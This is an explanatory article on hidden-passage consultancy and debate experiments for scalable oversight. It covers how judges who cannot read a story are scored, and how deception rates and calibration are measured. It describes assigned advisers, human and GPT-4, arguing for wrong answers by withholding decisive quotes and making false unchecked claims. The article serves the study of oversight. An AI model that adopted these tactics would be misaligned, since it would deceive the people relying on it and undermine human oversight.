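# How well non-expert judges detect wrong answers, and know when they have, in hidden-passage consultancy and debate experiments

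## How a hidden-passage experiment works

A hidden-passage experiment measures how well people can judge claims they cannot check themselves. A participant, the judge, tries to pick the correct one of two answers to a question about a story without reading the story. One or two advisers who have read it each argue for the answer the researchers gave them, whether it is right or wrong. The judge relies on the advisers' arguments and the short excerpts they choose to quote.

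AI safety researchers built the design to reproduce a problem they expect to grow. People have always relied on advisers who know more than they do and may not be telling the truth. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could put everyone in that position on many questions at once. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising systems whose answers the supervisor cannot easily verify.

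Most of the rules described here come from two experiments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a New York University study, used people as advisers in most sessions and the language model GPT-4 in the rest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. Newer models have long since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo.

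### Why hide a text?

Hiding a passage from judges lets researchers be fairly sure that the judges don't already know the answer. A judge who has never seen a story cannot remember why its hero sold the guns. If researchers instead gave laypeople hard science questions and an expert to consult, some might remember the relevant chemistry or work out the answer themselves, and researchers would learn little about the adviser from a correct verdict. With a hidden passage, researchers also have an answer key, because other people have read the story at leisure and agreed on what happens in it. They would have no key for scoring verdicts on questions at the edge of human knowledge.

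Khan and colleagues first tried other set-ups. They had copies of GPT-4 debate exam questions from standard test collections, with another copy as the judge. On nine of ten collections, the judge did worse than a single model answering without a debate. On GPQA, a set of questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively for any answer. Models assigned the wrong answer to an exam question also tended to concede, partly because it is hard to write a convincing proof of a false result and partly because they had been trained to be honest. A wrong answer about a story of several thousand words is easier to defend, because the story usually contains some line that an advocate can interpret in its favour. These observations concern the models of 2023, and the team thought the harder set-ups were worth revisiting with stronger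 models.

The adviser's only guaranteed advantage over the judge is having read the text. An adviser who also reasons better than the judge might mislead in ways that these experiments never elicit, and both teams list this among the limitations of their work.

### The questions

Almost all of the material comes from one dataset, *QuALITY*. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read long texts and write multiple-choice questions with four options each. The writers earned bonuses for questions that were difficult but had one clear answer.

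Two groups of readers then tested every question. Five people saw the question and its options and had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, plus 5 seconds to answer. Three to five others read the whole text with no time limit. A question went into the Hard subset if most of the 45-second readers got it wrong while the untimed readers, taken together, got it right. Of the dataset's 6,737 questions, 3,360 are Hard.

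Even untimed readers sometimes disagree with the answer key. When Pang and colleagues had three new people answer each question in a sample, the majority vote matched the key on 89.1% of the Hard questions. A judge who chooses an answer marked wrong may therefore occasionally be right. To reduce this problem, the later experiments filtered the questions further. Both teams kept only questions on which every untimed reader had chosen the keyed answer, and dropped those that a sentence or two of the story would settle. Some doubtful questions remained, and Michael and colleagues estimated that their judges could realistically reach at most about 92.5% accuracy.

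The experimenters cut each question's four options to two, keeping the right answer and the wrong one that the untimed readers had marked as the best "distractor", meaning the most tempting. A judge who guesses will therefore be right 50% of the time on average, and the adviser assigned the wrong answer has something defensible to argue for.

Both teams used only the part of QuALITY that comes from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. These texts are mostly science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. Few of today's judges will have read them, and real-world knowledge is little help with invented settings and plots. Judges at New York University did start out unsure. In 91% of debates, they put each answer's chance of being correct between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument. In the 2024 experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were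 right 60% of the time, so the wording of the answers probably provides a small clue.

### One question, two sessions

An invented story can illustrate the New York University rules. Marek keeps a radio beacon on a moon of Saturn, and he switches it off on the night a supply ship is due. The question is why he does this. The right answer is that he wants to keep the ship's crew away from a fever in the settlement. The best distractor is that he wants revenge on the company that stranded him on the moon.

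In consultancy, the judge has one adviser, the consultant. Here, a random draw has assigned her the revenge answer, which is wrong, so she is an incorrect consultant (the original papers often say "dishonest"). The judge reads the question and both answers and enters 50% for each. The consultant may then write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of verified quotes, which the software has confirmed appear word for word in the story. She describes Marek's eleven lonely years and quotes the line "They had sent no letter, no relief, not even a calendar." The line is highlighted in yellow, so the judge knows that it is genuine, but he doesn't know what the surrounding text says.

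The judge moves to 65% for revenge and asks for the lines just before Marek throws the switch. She quotes "His hand did not shake. He pulled the lever down", which is also genuine, but leaves out the sentence before it, in which Marek counts the sick. The judge asks whether anything in the story supports the fever answer. She replies in her own words that somebody falls ill early on and recovers. This is false, but the screen doesn't show that, because the software checks only quotations. The judge settles on 75% for revenge and ends the session.

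His score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability he finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times he chose to continue. He ended with 25% on the fever, so the first term is −2. If he had stayed at 50%, it would have been −1. The formula rewards a judge for reporting what he believes, and the small penalty for each continuation discourages him from prolonging the session until he has seen half the story. The researchers paid judges by the hour and used the scores for a leaderboard.

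In debate, the judge gets the same question but two advisers. Each can write 750 characters a turn, 250 of them for quotes, which is half the consultant's allowance. They write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The first debater argues for revenge and uses the line about the letters. The second argues for the fever and quotes "Nineteen aboard, and not one of them coughing." After that, the judge and the two debaters take turns. The judge sees the new speeches only when both are finished, because the debater on the wrong side often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal which one that is.

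The judge moves to 60% for the fever and asks the first debater to explain the coughing. The first debater suggests that Marek envies the healthy crew. The second quotes the sentence that the consultant had withheld: "Eleven sick, he counted, and four in the ground." The judge ends the debate at 90% for the fever. He saw the sentence because the second debater had read the story and wanted him to see it. In consultancy, only the judge had a reason to look for it, and he did not know it existed.

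Real debates do not always go this way, because the debater with the right answer can overlook the decisive line or the judge can miss its point. Michael and colleagues report a similar real pair, one consultancy and one debate about a spy story, which they call cherry-picked. The judge in the consultancy finished 60% confident in the wrong answer, while the judge in the debate finished 99% confident in the right one.

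Khan and colleagues changed some of the rules. Their sessions always ran for three rounds, and the debaters wrote simultaneously in every round. Consultants had up to 300 words per argument and debaters up to 150 each, which kept the total amount of text comparable. A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified or unverified. The team instructed judges to trust only verified quotes. They point out that without some such check, the adviser for the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge couldn't find out. So the results apply to settings where an adviser can point to evidence the judge has reason to trust.

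### Static and interactive sessions

Both sessions about Marek were interactive, meaning the judge questioned the advisers along the way, as in all of the New York University sessions. In a static session, the judge reads a finished transcript and gives a verdict. Khan and colleagues ran both kinds to control for how much the human judge had contributed.

A static debate is easy to produce because two debaters can argue without a questioner. A static consultancy needs one, and here GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant before the human judge saw anything. The verdict therefore depends partly on how well GPT-4-Turbo did this. The judge cannot ask to see other lines from the story, such as those before Marek throws the switch.

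### The even split

The consultant argues for the right answer in half of the sessions. If a judge's accuracy is *c* with correct consultants and *i* with incorrect ones, the judge's overall accuracy is (*c* + *i*)/2. A judge who accepts the consultant's answer at a fixed rate *b*, regardless of what the consultant says, has *c* = *b* and *i* = 1 − *b*, and so scores 50%. This includes judges who always or never believe the consultant. To beat 50%, a judge has to believe correct consultants more often than incorrect ones.

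A random draw for each session may not come out even. Khan and colleagues found that some of their human judges had met more incorrect consultants than other judges had, so to compare individual judges, they calculated *c* and *i* separately and weighted them equally.

The judges in New York knew that a consultant might mislead them, but not which kind of consultant they had in a given session. The same 19 people took turns as judges and advisers, and in regular feedback sessions they shared tactics, including ways to expose a consultant who was hiding something. They were told to identify the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. They learned the right answer as soon as each session ended, whereas the human judges in 2024 got no feedback after their initial training. Neither group resembles people who consult a chatbot and assume that it is trying to help.

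### Where the design comes from

The debate half goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in a zero-sum game while a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the best way to win is to be truthful. The theoretical support is an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. A judge with limited (polynomial) time who checks answers directly can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once supplied. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and that most theorists believe is far larger.

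"AI Safety via Debate" first tested debate with a judge that, like the judge in a hidden-passage experiment, had only part of the information. The judge was a small image classifier that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The hidden-passage experiments differ from this proposal in several ways. The researchers assign the answers to ensure that one side is wrong, whereas the original proposal let debaters choose their own. In interactive sessions, the judge can speak between turns. The New York team also dropped the rule that a judge must vote against any debater caught in a lie, because a debater with the right answer can misread the story and accidentally say something false.

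The design also draws on "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, the model's ability falls between that of non-experts, who know too little to check its work, and that of experts, who can check it. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model using some technique, and the experts judge how well they succeeded. Samuel Bowman and colleagues turned this into a research programme in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) and had people answer hard questions by talking to a chatbot. In a hidden-passage experiment, the judge is the non-expert, and the untimed readers of QuALITY supply the expert judgement in advance. Human advisers, if there are any, stand in for future, capable AI systems.

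The design has stayed in use. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used QuALITY again and hid the story from judges entirely, whereas some 2022 studies had let judges see it briefly. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwich design to people who request software in plain language and cannot check the result.

The New York team developed consultancy themselves in June 2023 as a baseline for debate. They conceived it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Researchers had already documented mild forms of the problem, such as models that repeat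 users' opinions back to them.

Consultancy exaggerates that danger in two ways. The incorrect consultant tries to persuade the judge of a falsehood, whereas an ordinary model might come to mislead people without being told to. The consultant also argues for the wrong answer half the time, while a model trained on human approval may well be right more often than that, as Michael and colleagues note. A deception rate from these experiments therefore measures how often an adviser who has read the text and is trying to win can persuade a judge of the wrong answer, and is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misleads its users.

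## How deception and calibration are measured

Hidden-passage experiments usually report the judges' overall accuracy as their main result. But two groups of judges can each be right 74% of the time even though incorrect consultants deceive one group far more often than the other. One group may also be confident mostly when it is right, while the other is equally confident in all its verdicts. Researchers therefore also need to measure the deception rate, calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) and discrimination (whether judges are more confident in right verdicts than in wrong ones).

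### Accuracy with correct and incorrect consultants

Let *c* again be the judges' accuracy with correct consultants and *i* their accuracy with incorrect ones. The deception rate is *d* = 1 − *i*. If *c* is 88% and *i* is 60%, overall accuracy is 74% and incorrect consultants deceive the judges 40% of the time. If *c* is 60% and *i* is 88%, overall accuracy is still 74%, but the judges are so suspicious that incorrect consultants deceive them only 12% of the time, while correct consultants fail to convince them 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that their judges were more accurate with correct consultants when the consultants were people, but more accurate with incorrect ones when the consultant was GPT-4.

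The deception rate includes some judges who would have chosen the wrong answer without any help, so a rate of 40% does not mean that consultants talked judges out of the right answer in 40% of sessions. In the 2024 experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time. To find out how much an incorrect consultant increases judges' errors, researchers have to compare the deception rate with the error rate of people who answer the same questions with no adviser.

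The deception rate is also less precise than overall accuracy, because only about half the sessions have an incorrect consultant. With 50 such sessions, an observed rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The rate also counts a judge who ends at 51% for the wrong answer the same as one who ends at 99%, which is one reason to ask judges for probabilities.

### How far to trust a verdict

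An overseer who receives a verdict usually won't know whether the judge's consultant was correct. The overseer does know whether the judge agreed with the consultant. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into the chance that the verdict is right. Suppose a share π of consultants are correct. Judges agree with a correct consultant with probability *c* and with an incorrect one with probability *d*. When a judge agrees with the consultant, the chance that the verdict is right is

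π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*d*).

When a judge rejects the consultant's answer, it is

(1 − π)*i* / ((1 − π)*i* + π(1 − *c*)).

In these experiments π is ½, and the formulas shorten to *c*/(*c* + *d*) and *i*/(*i* + 1 − *c*).

If *c* is 88% and *i* is 60%, as before, then in 100 sessions with correct consultants and 100 with incorrect ones, the judges agree with 88 correct consultants and 40 incorrect ones, so 69% of their agreements (88 of 128) are right. They reject 60 incorrect consultants and 12 correct ones, so 83% of their rejections (60 of 72) are right. These judges deserve more trust when they reject a consultant than when they agree with one. A judge who reported 74% confidence after every session would be well calibrated overall, but 5 percentage points overconfident when agreeing and 9 points underconfident when rejecting.

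A judge's agreement multiplies the odds that the consultant is correct by *c*/*d*, which is 2.2 here. If judges believe correct and incorrect consultants equally often, the ratio is 1 and the overseer learns nothing from their agreement.

The reliability of a verdict depends on π, so a figure from an experiment with an even split can't be applied to an adviser who is usually right. If 90% of advisers are correct and *c* and *d* stay the same, the judges are right 95% of the time when they agree with an adviser but only 36% of the time when they reject one. Their overall accuracy is 85%, so they would do better to believe every adviser and be right 90% of the time. In practice *c* and *d* would probably change too, since judges who knew that most advisers were correct would presumably believe them more often.

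### Calibration and discrimination

Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities partly because they expected some debates to be too confusing to settle. In those debates, a judge can still be useful by reporting doubt instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer, but only if judges' confidence tracks how often they are right.

The usual way to check is a calibration curve, which plots accuracy against confidence. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and work out how many in each bin were right. If the judges are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's average confidence, since the verdicts in a 90–100% bin might nearly all be at 99%. Expected calibration error condenses the curve into one number:

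ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n* is the total number of verdicts, *n*_b is the number in bin *b*, and the sum runs over all bins.

Suppose three invented judges are each right on 74 of 100 verdicts. Judge A reports 74% confidence every time. Judge B reports 90% confidence on 60 verdicts, of which 54 are right, and 50% on the other 40, of which 20 are right. Judge C reports 95% confidence every time. A and B both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because their accuracy equals their confidence in every bin. C's ECE is 0.95 − 0.74 = 0.21.

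Suppose an overseer can have someone check 40 of the verdicts by reading the stories behind them. B's confidence shows which 40 to pick, and 90% of the remaining 60 are right. A is as well calibrated as B but much less useful, because A's confidence doesn't show which verdicts to check. Neither does C's. With A or C, about 74% of the remaining verdicts will be right whichever 40 are checked.

Selective accuracy measures what the overseer gains this way. It is the share of verdicts at or above a chosen confidence threshold that are right, and coverage is the share of all verdicts that reach the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, B has a coverage of 60% and a selective accuracy of 90%. None of A's verdicts reach that threshold, and all 100 of C's do. Because judges use the confidence scale so differently, comparing them at the same coverage is fairer than comparing them at the same threshold.

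Selective accuracy also depends on how accurate the judges were across all their verdicts. Khan and colleagues report that debate had higher selective accuracy than consultancy at every threshold. Part of that lead arose because debate judges were right more often before any verdicts were set aside. The result favors debate for an overseer who wants accurate verdicts, but it doesn't establish that debate judges are better at knowing when they are wrong.

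The area under the ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar engineering) isolates that ability. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold, and shows the share of right verdicts that pass it against the share of wrong verdicts that pass it. A threshold of 90% lets through 54 of B's 74 right verdicts but only 6 of the 26 wrong ones. The area under the whole curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

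ROC area = P(confidence_right > confidence_wrong) + ½ P(confidence_right = confidence_wrong)

B has 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. B was more confident in the right verdict in 54 × 20 = 1,080 of them, and 724 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so B's area is (1,080 + 362)/1,924, or about 0.75. All of A's and C's pairs are ties, so their area is 0.5, the same as if they had assigned their confidence at random.

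Researchers usually pool verdicts from many judges, which can make individual judges look more discerning than they are. Suppose one judge always says 90% and is right 90% of the time, and another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Neither judge's confidence separates his right verdicts from his wrong ones, so each has an ROC area of 0.5. If each gives 100 verdicts, the pooled area is 0.70. An overseer could use the difference in confidence to prefer the better judge's verdicts, but the pooled area doesn't measure whether a particular judge knows when an adviser has misled him.

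### Scoring rules

A judge could get an ECE of zero by working out his average accuracy and repeating it, as A does. Researchers who want to know what judges really think about each question need a score that rewards them for saying so. The two in common use are the Brier score and the logarithmic score:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Logarithmic score = (1/*n*) Σ log₂(probability given to the correct answer)

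In the Brier score, *p* is the confidence in the chosen answer, and *y* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower Brier scores are better. Logarithmic scores are at most zero, and higher is better. The New York University judges competed on a logarithmic score with a small penalty for each extra round.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a judge who wants the best expected score should report exactly what he believes. Suppose he believes an answer has probability *q* of being correct but reports *p*. The Brier score he should expect is

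*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only (*p* − *q*)² depends on what he reports, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. For the logarithmic score, misreporting lowers the expected score by

*q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. Michael and colleagues include a proof for their own rule. The penalty for extra rounds does not affect the proof, because at the end of a session the penalty is the same whatever probability the judge reports.

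The judge in the consultancy about Marek's beacon ended at 75% for revenge. If he believes that, reporting 75% gives him an expected logarithmic score of −0.81, before the penalty. Reporting 50% would give him −1, and reporting 95% would give him −1.14 on average. Many natural-looking scoring rules don't make honest reporting the best strategy. If he instead lost points equal to the distance between his probability and the truth, he could expect to lose 0.375 by reporting 75% and only 0.25 by claiming to be certain.

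A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport confidence, but it only works if judges care about their score. Michael and colleagues made the penalty for extra rounds small enough that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round if it raised their confidence by two percentage points. The judges still often stopped too early, perhaps because another round also took time and effort.

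The three invented judges compare as follows:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 74% on all | 90% on 60, 50% on 40 | 95% on all |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.83 | −0.68 | −1.18 |
| ROC area | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on the 60 most confident verdicts (ties broken at random) | 74% | 90% | 74% |

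B scores best and C worst under both rules. A judge who always says 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of −1. C does slightly better than that on the Brier score but clearly worse on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A judge who gives the correct answer zero probability gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score is 1.

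The Brier score mixes calibration with other things. For judges who use only a few confidence levels, with one bin for each level, it splits exactly into

Σ (*n*_b/*n*)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − Σ (*n*_b/*n*)(accuracy_b − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*),

where *a* is overall accuracy. The opening sum measures miscalibration. The sum after the minus sign measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and the last term depends only on how often the judge is right. All three invented judges start from 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. B then gains 0.038 for separating good verdicts from doubtful ones, and C loses 0.044 for overconfidence.

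In their 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration, but a lower score can also come from greater accuracy. A judge who is right on 90 of 100 verdicts and always reports 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.19 for judge A, although both are perfectly calibrated. When judges are more accurate in debate than in consultancy, their Brier score will tend to be lower in debate even if their calibration is no better.

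### Why small samples exaggerate miscalibration

If a perfectly calibrated judge says 80% on 16 verdicts, her accuracy in that bin will differ from 80% by about 8 points on average. Some gap is unavoidable, because 13 correct verdicts out of 16 is 81% and 12 is 75%, and chance often makes it larger. The expected gap is roughly four-fifths of the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*_b), so halving it takes four times as many verdicts.

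The ECE ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 100 verdicts, 20 each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, the ECE will average about 0.07 rather than zero. Michael and colleagues' ECEs range from 0.11 to 0.17 and are each based on 76 to 154 verdicts, so an error of this size could matter.

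In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show that the bias in a version of ECE that squares the gaps is at most the number of bins divided by the number of forecasts, and can be of that order. In their example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster uses every probability from 0 to 100% equally often. With ten bins and 100 forecasts, the estimated squared error averages about 0.017, a typical gap of 13 points per bin. More data reduces the bias only if each bin gets more forecasts. When they added bins as the data grew, keeping about 20 forecasts in each, the estimate stayed too high.

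The bias is largest for the best-calibrated judges, as the simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also indicate. If a judge is truly 20 points overconfident in some bin, chance will shrink the measured gap about as often as it widens it, but if the true gap is zero, chance can only widen it. An experiment may therefore understate how much better calibrated one group is than another or, if one group gave fewer verdicts, show a difference where none exists. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes estimating the bias and subtracting it, though this correction is only a rule of thumb for the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps.

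Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide real calibration errors. For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time when she says 70% and 70% of the time when she says 90%. If she gives both answers equally often, a single bin covering both would have an average confidence and an accuracy of 80%, so her ECE would be zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms. Bins with equal numbers of verdicts are one compromise, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) cites evidence that they give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

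Chatterjee and Barber measure calibration without bins. They sort the forecasts by stated probability, multiply each forecast's error by the error of its neighbour, and average the products. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the errors of two neighbours are independent and the products average out to zero. If the forecaster is consistently overconfident in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign and the average is positive. The basic version assumes that no two forecasts are equal. Human judges often give round numbers, so their forecasts require the extension in the paper's appendix.

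Michael and colleagues dealt with sparse bins differently. Their calibration curves include the probabilities that judges gave after every turn as well as their final ones. The extra data points add less information than their number suggests, because all the probabilities from one session concern the same question and the same adviser or advisers.

A simple simulation can show whether an observed ECE is larger than chance would explain. The researcher keeps the judges' stated probabilities, simulates verdicts that are right at exactly those rates, as they would be if the judges were perfectly calibrated, and computes the ECE, repeating this thousands of times. If the simulated ECE is often as large as the observed one, the data contain little evidence of miscalibration. Lane describes this kind of test and related resampling methods for putting an error range around the estimate.

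### Wrong answer keys and capped scales

A judge can be right about a story and wrong according to the answer key. Suppose that a share *e* of the keys are wrong and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's confidence. Verdicts that are truly right with probability *m* will then match the key with probability

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*m*.

The formula assumes that a right answer is marked wrong as often as a wrong one is marked right. Verdicts given at 50% confidence then still match the key half the time, but at higher confidence the match rate drops towards 50%, and it drops most for the most confident verdicts, so a well-calibrated judge will look overconfident. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives a more general version in which the two error rates can differ.

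In the New York experiment, the debaters, who had read the stories, rated the keyed answer as completely arguable in 10% of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%. From this the team derived its ceiling of about 92.5% accuracy, which corresponds to an *e* of about 7.5%. At that rate, verdicts that are actually right 95% of the time would match the key only 88% of the time. Collecting more verdicts won't fix this, because the same proportion of keys will be wrong. Researchers who know *e* can reverse the formula, and Hanada and Futami show how to estimate error rates from several people's answers if their mistakes are independent.

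The real distortion at the top of the scale may be smaller. Questions with doubtful answer keys probably lead to inconclusive debates, so many of the faulty keys should belong to verdicts near 50%, where they have little effect on measured calibration. The New York judges were also asked to predict the key, so they should have allowed for the question writer's mistakes. If about one key in thirteen is wrong, a judge who keeps saying 99% is overconfident about the key.

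Wrong answer keys also raise the measured deception rate. When the key is wrong, a consultant marked as incorrect is defending the right answer, and judges will usually believe her. If *e* is the share of keys that are wrong, *d* the true deception rate and *c* the rate at which judges believe a consultant who is defending the right answer, the measured rate is (1 − *e*)*d* + *ec*. With *e* at 5%, *d* at 40% and *c* at 88%, the measured rate would be about 42%.

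Limiting the probabilities that judges can enter also distorts the calibration curve. Khan and colleagues let judges give an answer between 5% and 95%, so confidence in the chosen answer ran from 55% to 95%. A judge who is 99% sure, and right 99% of the time, has to enter 95% and looks underconfident. One who would have entered 100% but is right only 90% of the time appears overconfident by 5 points instead of 10. A judge who is purely guessing has to enter 55% and looks slightly overconfident. Khan and colleagues found that judges in debates were underconfident. The cap could explain up to 5 points of that among the most confident verdicts, but none of it in the middle of the scale. Because the cap also records all confidence from 95% to 100% as 95%, an overseer can't tell which verdicts a judge was certain of and which he was only fairly sure about.

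## Human consultants and debaters: the New York University experiment of 2023

### Participants and rules

Michael and colleagues wanted to test debate with the most skilled advisers available in early 2023, so they hired people rather than use AI models. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were on the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

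For each story, usually two or three participants read the text and acted as advisers, while the others judged. Each person judged only one question per story, so that what they learned in one session could not help them in another. Advisers and judges saw each other's names only after finishing a session and filling in a questionnaire about it. They wrote their turns on a website they could log in to at any time, so a session could last for days.

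Judges decided when to end a session, lost 0.05 points for each extra round and learned the right answer afterwards. Their screen listed the verified quotes in the order they appear in the story and showed the score a judge would get by stopping now, depending on which answer was right. A debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Someone defending a wrong answer therefore scored higher if the judge ended at 60% for the right answer instead of 95%, even though the judge chose the right answer either way.

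GPT-4 replaced the human advisers in 163 of the 413 sessions, but all the judges were people. The team used a version that could take in about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for the story, which averaged 6,300 tokens, and two example sessions with their own stories. They instructed GPT-4 to persuade the judge, support everything with evidence and never concede.

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | ECE of final verdicts | Average score | Score at constant, calibrated confidence |
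|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 | −0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 | −0.72 |

The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the score that a judge with the same accuracy would get, before any penalty for extra rounds, by always reporting that accuracy as their confidence.

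### Accuracy and length

Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. These two figures did not differ significantly from each other or from the human ones.

Human debates also took fewer rounds than consultancies, with an average of 2.7 compared with 4.0. That ratio matches Michael and colleagues' description of debates as 68% of the length of consultancies. The difference in text was probably smaller, because debaters used more of their allowance per round than consultants did. Multiplying the averages suggests that a debate contained about nine-tenths as much adviser text as a consultancy.

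However, judges saw much less of the story in human debates than in human consultancies, on average 3.5% compared with 5.8%. The team suggests that consultants quote more because judges have little reason to believe their unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent has had a chance to refute it and hasn't. Because judges saw so little of the story in either format, their verdicts must have depended heavily on what the advisers chose to show and how they explained it.

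### How often incorrect consultants succeeded

Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges in 40% of their sessions. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if exactly half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right about 88% of the time with those arguing for the correct one. With sides drawn at random for 96 sessions, the share arguing for the wrong answer could easily differ from half by five percentage points, which would put the 88% anywhere from 85% to 91%.

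habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, was puzzled that the deception rate seemed so low, and argued that a consultant who refused to answer any questions would force the judge to guess, and so should succeed half the time. Julian Michael, the paper's lead author, replied that the judge can see which answer the consultant is defending. A correct consultant has no reason to stay silent, so silence would reveal an incorrect one. To succeed, an incorrect consultant has to answer questions and produce quotes under cross-examination, as a correct one would.

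About 48 sessions had an incorrect human consultant, so the 95% range for the deception rate runs from roughly 26% to 54%. That range includes 50%, the rate at which judges would pick the wrong answer by guessing, so the experiment doesn't establish that judges facing an incorrect consultant did better than guessers. But judges agreed with about 88% of correct consultants and only 40% of incorrect ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

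GPT-4 was much less successful. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, a deception rate of 13%, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Bayes' rule then gives the reliability of the judges' verdicts, again assuming an even split:

| | Human consultant | GPT-4 consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with a correct consultant | 88% | 74% |
| Judge agrees with an incorrect consultant | 40% | 13% |
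| Verdict is right when the judge agrees | 69% | 85% |
| Verdict is right when the judge disagrees | 83% | 77% |

The judges' rejections were more reliable when the consultant was human, but their agreement was more reliable when the consultant was GPT-4. Judges accepted about 64% of the human consultants' answers and 44% of GPT-4's, so part of the difference is that they were more willing to believe people. But they were also better at telling correct consultants from incorrect ones when the consultant was GPT-4. Their agreement multiplied the odds that the consultant was correct by 2.2 for a person and by 5.7 for GPT-4.

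### Why GPT-4 deceived so few judges

Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. A judge who caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, had a strong sign that it was arguing for the wrong one. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges saw no such sign, but they couldn't be sure that another question wouldn't have revealed one. Some doubt therefore remained, and judges rejected a quarter of its correct answers.

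The participants' advice supports this account. In the feedback sessions, they recommended asking GPT-4 to summarise the whole story or discuss the other answer, because its replies often revealed that it was lying. They also treated a shortage of quotes, or quotes unrelated to the surrounding argument, as signs of dishonesty. The team suspects that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest made it a worse liar than its general ability would suggest, and adds that better prompts might have brought out more skill.

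GPT-4 was a weak advocate for right answers too. Its consultants used 169 of the 500 characters available for new quotes per round, while human consultants used 402. In GPT-4 debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in human debates. In one published transcript, the debaters argue over whether a spy sold weapons to two Cubans to make trouble for the Americans or to use the Cubans as scapegoats. Both copies of GPT-4 open with the same line of dialogue and keep returning to it, although the judge asks for more evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave GPT-4 debaters an average of 1.6 for engaging with their opponent's arguments, and human debaters 2.5.

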